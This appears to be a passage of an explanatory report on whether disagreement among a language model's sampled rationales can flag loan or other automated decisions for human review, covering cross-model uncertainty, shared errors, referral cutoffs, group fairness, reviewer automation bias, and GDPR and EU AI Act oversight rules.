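Suppose a model's rejections of an applicant have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another but only 0.60 to other models' responses. Self-disagreement is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, which looks safe. The cross-model gap is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, so the two scores add up to 0.40. The similarity among the model's own responses cancels out in this sum, so the total depends only on how well those responses match the other models'.

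Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company, on ten tasks that included factual questions, mathematics, translation and summarization. They calculated total uncertainty from two responses by each of the five models and self-disagreement from ten responses by a single model, so both measures used ten responses. Total uncertainty consistently predicted errors better than self-disagreement did.

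The cross-model gap was most useful when the target model's repeated responses varied little, which is when self-disagreement gives the least warning of errors. Among the 5% of responses with the lowest self-disagreement, the gap was significantly larger for wrong responses than for right ones. This difference weakened as self-disagreement increased.

The method assumes that the models are about equally capable. If the others were much weaker, their mistakes would make the target model's correct responses look doubtful. The method also works best when a question has only one correct answer. MIT EECS's account of the research, *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, notes that it may do worse on open-ended tasks.

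Two models could reject the same applicant on different but sound grounds, and a score based on disagreement between their responses would count the difference as uncertainty. Hamidieh and colleagues compared whole responses and did not score verdicts and reasons separately. A bank might do better to ask each model narrow questions with definite answers, such as whether the applicant's debt is within the limit.

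### Errors that different models share

Comparing models can't expose an error that all of them make. Tan and colleagues found few such errors when they paired two models, but other studies have found many more.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

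These figures show that voting is a poor way to correct errors, but disagreement could still warn of them. The majority was wrong on 15.7% of questions, while at least one model was right on 98.4%, so at least one model gave the correct answer in about nine out of ten of the majority's errors. Referring every question with any dissent would have caught those errors. It would also have referred every question that the majority got right but at least one of the 15 models got wrong, possibly many.

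*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures how much information extra models add when they make rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.906 between two estimates from the same model and 0.591 between estimates from different models. If n estimates have errors with correlation r, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. Thirty estimates from different models are therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and thirty from the same model about 1.10. Changing models helps more than repeating one, but it provides nowhere near thirty separate opinions. Using models from different families did not clearly help, since errors within a family were not distinguishably more correlated.

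Larger commercial models also share errors. In Ding's exploratory comparison on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong. By chance alone, they would have matched on about 31%, or between four and five questions. Some apparent errors may be faults in the test. On one question, every model chose D although the answer key listed B.

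*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unexpected event surprises every forecaster, but human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

Models can also disagree for reasons that have little to do with error. In Ku and Siddiqui's data, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B reached different decisions on 19 of the 50 cases, and in 18 of those Llama approved and GPT-OSS declined. Llama approved 46% of cases and GPT-OSS only 12%, which suggests that GPT-OSS was simply stricter, although the two models also ran with different settings. A bank that referred every such disagreement would send 38% of its files to reviewers. It would have to give both models the same explicit lending policy and check that they approve similar shares of applicants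 before it could learn much about an individual file from a disagreement.

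## How would scattered cases be sent to human review?

A bank that wanted to act on rationale disagreement could process each loan file in four steps:

1. Run the model on the file several times and save every verdict and rationale.
2. If the verdicts differ, refer the file to a loan officer.
3. If all the verdicts match, compare the reasons and calculate a disagreement score.
4. Refer the file if the score is above a cutoff. Otherwise, issue the verdict.

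Checking the verdicts first saves work, because a split vote is already a strong warning. But with current models, most files would reach the third step. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models judge how well 572 CVs fit a job, seven times each with identical input. A run's verdict differed from the most common verdict on the same CV 5.6% of the time for GPT-6 Luna and 1.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Even if each of Sol's dissenting verdicts concerned a different CV, about 88% of the CVs would have received unanimous verdicts. With a model this consistent, the number of referrals depends mainly on the cutoff for reasons.

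### Choosing the cutoff

The bank can choose a cutoff that keeps errors within a limit, or one that matches the number of files its officers can review.

To keep errors within a set limit, the bank calibrates the cutoff on past files with known outcomes, as ProbeGuard does with *Learn then Test*. The reviewers' workload then depends on how well the signal predicts errors. With the same calibration data, ProbeGuard would have sent clinicians 45% of unanimous questions under a 15% error limit and all of them under a 10% limit.

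A bank can set the cutoff by review capacity without knowing loan outcomes. If officers can review 200 of every 1,000 files, the bank sets the cutoff at the score that 20% of recent files exceed. This suits a lender that never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but it doesn't limit errors. Suppose a new type of loan makes the reasons scatter in 400 of every 1,000 files instead of 200. Officers would still review only the 200 with the highest scores, and the bank would decide the other 200 scattered files automatically. With a fixed cutoff chosen to limit errors, all 400 would go to officers and the queue would grow.

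Ties make a capacity cutoff harder to apply. Eight reasons can be split into groups in only 22 size patterns, so many files will have the same score, and the cutoff will often fall among tied files. If the bank breaks ties at random, some applicants will get a review and others with the same score won't. Ul Haq and colleagues found a similar problem with shortlists of the five best CVs. On average, 18.3% of the places on Sol's shortlists and 29.6% on Luna's changed from run to run, partly because coarse scores produced ties at the cutoff. The bank could instead break ties with another signal, such as stated confidence.

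### What reviewers would receive

Suppose a bank's model makes 1,000 unanimous decisions, of which 100 are wrong. The reasons scatter in 40% of the wrong decisions and 25% of the right ones. If the bank refers every scattered case to its officers, they receive 40 wrong decisions and 225 right ones. The table compares this with choosing 265 files at random.

| | Referred for scatter | Referred at random |
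|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 265 | 265 |
| Wrong decisions among them | 40 (15.1%) | about 26.5 (10%) |
| Files decided automatically | 735 | 735 |
| Wrong decisions among them | 60 (8.2%) | about 73.5 (10%) |

For the same amount of work, officers would see 13 or 14 more errors, reviewing 6.6 files for each error instead of 10. But 225 applicants would wait for a review their files did not need, and 60 wrong decisions would still go out.

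These numbers are invented, but a yes-or-no flag with these rates has an AUROC of 0.575, close to the 0.587 that ProbeGuard's measure of rationale agreement reached on unanimous medical questions.

Even a better signal can leave many errors unreviewed. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers in which a model's token probabilities indicated at least 95% confidence. Qwen-8B got 73.8% of these answers right. Withholding the least confident fifth raised accuracy among the rest to 79.3%. For every 1,000 such answers, reviewers would receive 200, of which about 96 would be wrong, compared with about 52 if the 200 were chosen at random. About 166 errors would remain among the other 800.

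### A stability check for automated job interviews

*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, November 2026), a study of automated job interviews, is the closest thing to a field test of such a referral rule. It used 540 invented interview answers for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. GPT-5.4 mini wrote each answer in three wordings: standard, conversational and concise.

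For each answer, a language model looked for evidence on three criteria and quoted the passages it relied on. Software checked that the quotations appeared in the answer. The system recommended the candidate if all three criteria had positive evidence, rejected the candidate if any had negative evidence, and otherwise deferred the decision. When the three wordings had the same meaning, a final check called the stability gate deferred all three unless they all led to recommendation or all led to rejection.

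| | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions before the stability gate | 192 | 195 |
| Disagreed with the reference | 26 (13.5%) | 8 (4.1%) |
| Extra deferrals from the gate | 26 | 11 |
| Disagreed with the reference | 11 | 1 |
| Decisions left after the gate | 166 | 184 |
| Disagreed with the reference | 15 (9.0%) | 7 (3.8%) |

The gate worked well in validation. Of the 26 decisions it deferred, 11 disagreed with the reference, compared with the three or four expected from a random choice of 26. In the test, only one of its 11 extra deferrals disagreed with the reference, and a random choice of 11 would include at least one such disagreement over a third of the time. The test therefore gives almost no evidence that the gate singled out bad decisions.

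The other ten extra deferrals in the test came from five answers for which two wordings led to a recommendation and the third to a deferral. Because the rule required unanimity, the single deferral in each case meant that two recommendations that agreed with the reference were also deferred. A majority rule would have accepted them. A simpler method, which scored each answer numerically, disagreed with the reference less often (2.0%) but deferred 62 answers, compared with 32 for the full system.

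The gate measured whether decisions were stable across wordings but did not compare reasons, so the study is only indirect evidence about disagreement among reasons. The answers were synthetic, AI produced most of the reference judgments, and nobody reviewed the deferred cases. A real candidate gives one answer, so an employer would have to generate the other wordings, which could change the meaning. In the test, each of the 72 sets was meant to contain equivalent wordings, but 25 were judged during annotation not to.

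### When is a referral worth its cost?

If reviewers correct every error they receive, a referral pays for itself when

chance that the verdict is wrong × cost of an error > cost of a review

In the invented loan example, 15.1% of the referred decisions are wrong, so referral is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 6.6 times as much as a review. An error may cost that much on a mortgage, but not on a small purchase on credit. The bank should also count the applicant's losses, because a wrongly rejected applicant may bear most of the harm.

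Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a content-moderation system around the costs of human review and of errors. They estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' pay and the cost of an error from the business a company loses when customers leave. By their estimate, a review costs about 64% as much as an error, so sending a case to review saves money only if the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong.

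In one research team's system, a language model decides whether a post breaks a rule. It can answer yes or no, or flag insufficient evidence or an unclear policy. A small statistical model then estimates the chance that the decision is right, using the token probabilities, the stated confidence and any use of either flag. The team proposes sending posts with insufficient evidence to senior reviewers and using those where the policy is unclear to improve it.

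The system does not compare sampled reasons. Bachar and colleagues note that repeated sampling is expensive for large-scale content moderation. They tried measures based on token probabilities in the model's step-by-step reasoning, but left them out of the reported results because asking for reasoning inflated the model's confidence and made that confidence a less accurate guide to errors.

They tested the system on GPT-4o mini's decisions about roughly 900 pairs of a text and a rule, including 135 wrong decisions:

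| Method | Referrals | Reported cost | Cost if each benefit counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refer | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Best single signal | 331 | $132 | about $229 |
| Learned system | 148 | $38 | about $127 |

The last column corrects for double counting in the cost formula. When a reviewer catches an error, the formula leaves out the cost of that error and then also subtracts it from the total. The reported figures imply that about 95 of the 148 referred decisions, or 64%, were wrong. A review costs 64% as much as an error, so if each benefit is counted once, the 148 reviews and the 40 remaining errors cost about as much as never referring any decisions.

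The learned system was still much better than the best single signal, which sent more than twice as many posts to human review but caught only slightly more errors. The learned system might also save money with a stricter cutoff. On videos, it clearly beat single signals for some models but did little or no better for others.

### Fitting referrals to a fixed workload

dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, studied a case in which reviewers' time sets the limit. After an earthquake or flood, a disaster manager may want a model to sort thousands of tweets but have time to check only some of the results. The researchers assumed that managers could check 20%. They had four models classify tweets from 16 disasters and then state the probability that each classification was right. The 20% with the lowest probabilities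 went to the manager, with ties broken at random.

They assumed that the manager would correct every error in that 20%. For GPT-4o and 500 tweets from an earthquake in Chile, this raised accuracy from 73% to 85%. Checking a random 20% would have raised it to 78%, and checking only misclassified tweets would have raised it to 93%. The manager would find about 60 of the 135 errors in the 100 tweets checked, compared with 27 in a random sample. For tweets about wildfires in Canada, accuracy rose from 92% to 99%.

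Selecting tweets by the model's stated confidence worked at least as well as random selection in nearly every test, but the benefit varied by model. It did no better than chance with Llama 3.1 8B on tweets about floods in India, and slightly worse with Mistral 7B on tweets about a cyclone in Vanuatu. The researchers also asked models to pick the most doubtful tweets directly from a list. This was less reliable, because the choice changed with the order of the list and some models returned the wrong number of tweets.

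Dela Cruz and colleagues read some of the selected tweets and found that many fitted more than one category because they contained several kinds of information. Loan files with several grounds for rejection could fill a reviewer's queue in the same way.

Another signal that takes little extra computation is the length of a model's reasoning. Reasoning models tend to write more on problems they get wrong. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, tested this on 500 of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark. To refer 10% of problems, for example, they set the cutoff at the length that 10% of responses exceed.

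Referring the 7.5% of problems with the longest responses cut Qwen3 235B's error rate on the rest from 3% to about 1%. The model made 14 errors, so the 38 or so referred problems must have contained about two-thirds of them. Referring 20% of problems raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 94% to 97%, and most of that gain came from the first 7.5%. Selecting problems by response length did not help for OpenAI's o3.

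Measuring length requires only one run. Qwen3 took an average of 126 seconds per problem, so eight runs in a row would take about 17 minutes. Running them at the same time would avoid the delay but still use eight times as much compute as one run.

Zellinger and Thomson also tried to shorten the wait by giving each problem first to a faster model without a reasoning mode, Llama 3.1 405B. The system used the faster model's answer, passed the problem to the reasoning model or referred it to a person, depending on the probability the faster model assigned to its answer being true. When the faster model handled 60% of the problems without the reasoning model, average response times fell by 37% to 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Average accuracy across different referral rates fell from 96% to 91% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 99% to 93% for Qwen3. The time saved was less than expected because the problems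 that reached the reasoning model were harder than average and took longer.

Like dela Cruz and colleagues, Zellinger and Thomson assume that the human reviewer never makes a mistake. The results therefore show how well each signal selects cases, and they overstate how accurate the final decisions would be.

### Who gets referred?

A single cutoff can affect groups differently. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) discusses consumer credit in the United Kingdom. A credit model may be less certain about applicants from groups with little lending history. If the lender withholds uncertain predictions, those applicants wait longer, and the result depends more on which loan officer they get. The paper argues that this can be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even if the cutoff is not based on a protected characteristic.

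They prefer to show the officer every prediction and add a warning to the uncertain ones. They consider this easier to defend legally but are unsure whether it leads to better decisions. A bank following this approach with rationale disagreement would show the officer the model's verdict with a note that its reasons differ, instead of withholding the verdict.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, found unequal referral less often than one might expect. They did not use language models. Instead, they trained 101 versions of a simpler model on different samples of the same data and withheld a prediction when the versions disagreed too much. If B₀ of the B versions predict one outcome and B₁ the other, the chance that two of them agree is

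1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The system made a prediction only if this was at least 0.75. With 101 versions, this requires about 86 of them to agree.

On Old Adult, a standard dataset for predicting people's incomes, the error rate was close to 40% among the withheld cases and 8% among the rest, compared with 17% for a single model. The system withheld more predictions about men and also reduced the error rate more for them, with false negatives falling from 11.6% to 7.6% for men and from 5.3% to 3.5% for women. Cooper and colleagues argue that referring one group more often may be better than making more arbitrary and inaccurate predictions about that group.

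Such differences were rare in other datasets. In New York mortgage data, the system withheld predictions at roughly equal rates for Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants. False negatives fell from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic applicants and from 9.4% to 2.2% for non-Hispanic applicants, although the gap between the groups widened slightly.

Some groups can benefit less than others even when their cases are referred at the same rate. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers on five datasets of images and text, withholding the least confident predictions. Average accuracy rose on all five, but the groups with the lowest accuracy benefited least. When the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, withholding half the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for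 the next worst. When the task was to identify hair color in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the system withheld more predictions.

This happens when a model learns a shortcut that works for most people but fails for some. In chest X-rays, for example, a model may learn to recognize fluid around the lung by the tube that doctors use to treat it. It can then be confidently wrong about patients who haven't been treated yet.

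Rationale disagreement could fail in the same way. Suppose 1,000 applicants have a payslip format that the model usually misreads in the same way. The model gets 200 of these applications wrong and usually gives the same false income as its reason across samples, so the reasons scatter in only 10% of the wrong decisions, compared with 25% of the right ones. The bank refers 220 files, 20 of them wrong. Of the 780 decisions it makes automatically, 180 are wrong, so the error rate of automated decisions for this group rises from 20% to 23%, even if the signal works well for applicants as a whole.

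Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before withholding any predictions. Withholding then improved accuracy for all groups. Their training method requires group labels, and a bank that uses a commercial model usually can't retrain it that way.

Another possible remedy is to set a separate cutoff for each group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this with three small language models on exam questions grouped by topic and difficulty. When the mix of questions changed after calibration, a single cutoff exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate cutoffs, two of the models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on one exam, but the share of questions those two models answered was 22 to 37 percentage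 points lower than with a single cutoff. On a harder exam, some models answered no questions when separate cutoffs were used.

Error limits are especially hard to guarantee for small groups. If the model made no errors in n past decisions about a group, the bank can be 95% confident that the model's error rate for that group is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound falls below 10% only when n is at least 29, so with fewer past decisions the bank cannot certify a 10% limit even if the model has never made a mistake. For groups that are too small, the method that Salem and colleagues tested uses the cutoff for a broader group, which does not guarantee the limit for the smaller one. Separate cutoffs for groups such as women or ethnic minorities could also raise legal questions, since the bank would be treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

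None of these studies measured whether using rationale disagreement would send some groups' cases to review more often than others', but there is some reason to expect that it might. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that five models changed the style of their explanations, including length and amount of hedging, depending on the demographic group in the prompt. Longer explanations contain more claims that can differ between runs, so a measure that compares full texts could show more disagreement for one group even if the decisions are equally sound.

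A bank could check for this by calculating coverage and selective risk for each group, as *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) does for models that classify images. It should repeat the check over several runs. When Ul Haq and colleagues added a name or other demographic cue to CVs, 3.7% to 14.8% of the candidates on GPT-6.1 Sol's original shortlists lost their places. Running the model again on unchanged CVs changed 18.3% of the places, so a bank that made only one comparison could easily mistake random variation for bias, or miss a real bias.

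## Do reviewers correct the cases they are sent?

Flagging a doubtful case prevents harm only if the reviewer then makes a better decision than the model did. Reviewers miss some wrong verdicts and overturn some correct ones.

Take the 265 loan files that the bank referred because the reasons scattered. The model had decided 40 of them wrongly and 225 correctly. If officers correct a share c of the wrong verdicts and overturn a share d of the right ones, review reduces the number of errors only when

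40c > 225d

Suppose officers correct half of the wrong verdicts, which fixes 20 files. If they also overturn 10% of the right ones, they spoil 22 or 23 files, and the bank would have done better to send out the model's verdicts unreviewed. If they overturn only 5%, they spoil about 11, for a net gain of about nine files from 265 reviews. That is one error avoided for every 30 reviews, compared with one for every 6.6 if the officers made no mistakes.

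Officers therefore improve on the model only if they decide more than 84.9% of these files correctly, because that is the model's accuracy on them. A better signal would lower this threshold. If half of the referred verdicts were wrong, officers would only have to decide more than 50% correctly.

### When the model's advice is wrong

Reviewers who see a model's verdict may simply follow it, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026, NEJM AI) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on using language models and checking their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with the usual references.

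Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
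|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the reasoning score did not fall in the three cases with sound advice, it fell by about 28 points in the three with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

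Every physician in the trial had access to the model, so we can't tell whether wrong advice was worse than no advice. The physicians also had no warning about which cases were doubtful, and a flag might have made them more careful.

Experienced reviewers correct more wrong suggestions than inexperienced ones, but still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

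If loan officers made corrections and mistakes at the same rates as the very experienced radiologists, they would correct about 18 of the bank's 40 wrong decisions and change about 40 of the 225 right ones to wrong. They would probably do better, because a loan application has fewer possible verdicts than a mammogram has ratings.

Reviewers also ignore good advice. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly three-quarters of studies on the topic found that people overrode algorithms even after learning that the algorithms were more accurate. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarizes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

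### One rationale, all of them or none?

The bank must decide whether to show the officer the file alone, with one of the model's rationales, or with all eight. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) studied how rationales like these affect people's judgment. They took 100 everyday questions from two benchmarks, with one right and one wrong answer to each, and had GPT-4o argue both for and against every answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued for "bedroom" because it is a private space, and against it because many people share one.

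People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each combination, which gave 3,000 ratings. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study of the same questions. The table shows averages across the two benchmarks.

| Arguments shown | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
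|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Seeing an argument for a wrong answer made people rate that answer almost half a point more plausible. Seeing an argument for a right answer made them rate it less plausible, perhaps because defending an obvious answer suggests that it is open to doubt. Either kind of argument narrowed the gap in plausibility between right and wrong answers, and seeing both sides restored little of it.

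Palta and colleagues measured plausibility, not decisions, and GPT-4o's arguments added no evidence. A loan rationale could be more useful because it may point to a payslip that the officer can check. Still, the results are a reason to be careful about showing reviewers fluent arguments.

Showing an officer a single rationale seems the worst choice when the model's sampled reasons differ, because it supports the doubtful verdict and hides the disagreement that led to the referral. Showing all eight rationales would reveal the disagreement, but when the verdict is unanimous, they all support it. An officer might then take four different grounds for rejection as four good reasons to reject. The condition that presents arguments for both verdicts therefore resembles a split vote more than a unanimous one.

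Showing more of the model's reasoning may not help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave a second answer after seeing a model's response and a third after seeing its reasoning. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 7 to 6,900.

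If the officer sees only the file, the model can't sway the decision, but the officer also misses anything useful in the model's rationales, which matters if the model is usually right. As a compromise, the officer could decide from the file first and then see any factual conflicts among the rationales as questions, such as whether debt payments take 36% or 48% of income. The officer could check the answer in the file without reading an argument for either verdict.

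### Explaining the doubt instead of the verdict

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method, CLUE, that explains why a model is uncertain by naming conflicts in the evidence. For a claim and two passages of evidence, it works as follows:

1. Software calculates the model's uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities it gives to three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither.
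2. The software uses the model's attention weights, which govern how strongly the model links each word to the others, to find pairs of phrases that mattered to the verdict.
3. A language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. The original model receives the three most important pairs and explains how they affect its certainty.

With a loan file, the model might write that the payslip shows a monthly income of $3,000 but the bank statement shows deposits of only $2,200, so the officer knows what to check. CLUE finds conflicts within the evidence, whereas rationale disagreement is a conflict among the model's explanations of that evidence. CLUE doesn't require repeated sampling, but it needs access to the model's internal workings.

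Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims. Two came from versions of CLUE and one from a simpler prompt that also asked about conflicting evidence. A CLUE explanation ranked first for helpfulness 73% of the time, compared with 28% for the simpler prompt.

This preference for CLUE is weaker than it looks. The 73% seems to combine both versions of CLUE, because the two figures add up to about 100%. Two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so random rankings would put one of them first 67% of the time. For overall quality, the share was 68%, almost the same as chance. Agreement among the raters was also moderate to low.

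Sun and colleagues also tested whether the explanations reflected the model's actual uncertainty. They inserted random words into the input and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed the uncertainty most. The correlation was negative for the simpler prompt and positive for CLUE, but never above about 0.10.

Even a strong preference would not show that reviewers make better decisions. Palta and colleagues chose GPT-4o to write their arguments because people in a small preliminary study most often picked its explanations as the best and most believable. Those arguments then made wrong answers look more plausible. Sun and colleagues did not test whether CLUE helps people detect errors and leave that question to further research.

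### What the law requires

Two European laws set requirements for human review of automated decisions, but neither requires a bank to measure disagreement among reasons or use it to choose which files a person reviews.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists the exceptions: the person's express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorization by law. Article 22(3) requires a bank that relies on consent or a contract to at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

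These rights matter most for the files that the bank does not refer. If the system rejects an applicant because all eight rationales agree, the decision is still fully automated, and the bank needs one of the exceptions to make it. For a referred file, the bank can say that a person made the decision only if the officer really considers the file instead of approving every verdict unread.

The EU's AI Act regulates the review more directly. Its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, require that the people responsible be able to understand a system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. A bank might use rationale disagreement to help officers interpret a verdict. But Qazi and colleagues' results suggest that awareness of a model's limitations is not enough, since wrong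 advice misled physicians who had taken a course on evaluating it.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. A private lender's system already in use on the first date will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. The detailed technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and describes the rest as in development.

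### Testing the reasons on reviewers

None of these experiments measured whether officers decide flagged files better when they can see the model's differing reasons. A bank could test this by giving all its officers the file, the model's verdict and the flag, and showing the eight reasons to a randomly chosen half. Adding a third group that sees only the file would show whether the verdict itself misleads officers.

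The files should contain the model's own errors, because errors that researchers insert would not come with naturally scattered reasons. The files also need known answers, so the bank could use ones for which its written policy allows only one correct verdict. About 15% of the verdicts should be wrong, as in the bank's real referrals. If half were wrong, officers would learn to distrust the model more than they should at work.

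The bank should measure both the share of wrong verdicts that officers correct and the share of right ones that they overturn, because counting only corrected errors can make a harmful change look like a success. Suppose the rationales raise the first share from 50% to 60% and the second from 5% to 8%. Among the 265 referred files, officers would correct four more wrong verdicts but overturn about seven more right ones.

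The bank should also check the officers' reasons. The AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify* (2025), the preregistration of Qazi and colleagues' trial, describes scoring physicians on the findings they cite for and against each diagnosis, as well as on the diagnosis itself. The bank could similarly score whether an officer identified the right reason for a rejection, which it needs for its letter to the applicant.

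Such an experiment would have to be large. Each group would need about 385 reviews of wrong verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors corrected, at the usual 5% significance level. With 15.1% of the verdicts wrong, this means about 2,550 reviews per group, or 64 officers reviewing 40 files each. The number needed would be somewhat higher because decisions by the same officer are not independent.

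Reading eight rationales of 100 words each also takes about three minutes per file, which adds roughly 13 hours over 265 files. If the rationales led officers to correct four more errors without changing any more right decisions to wrong ones, each additional correction would take more than three hours of reading.
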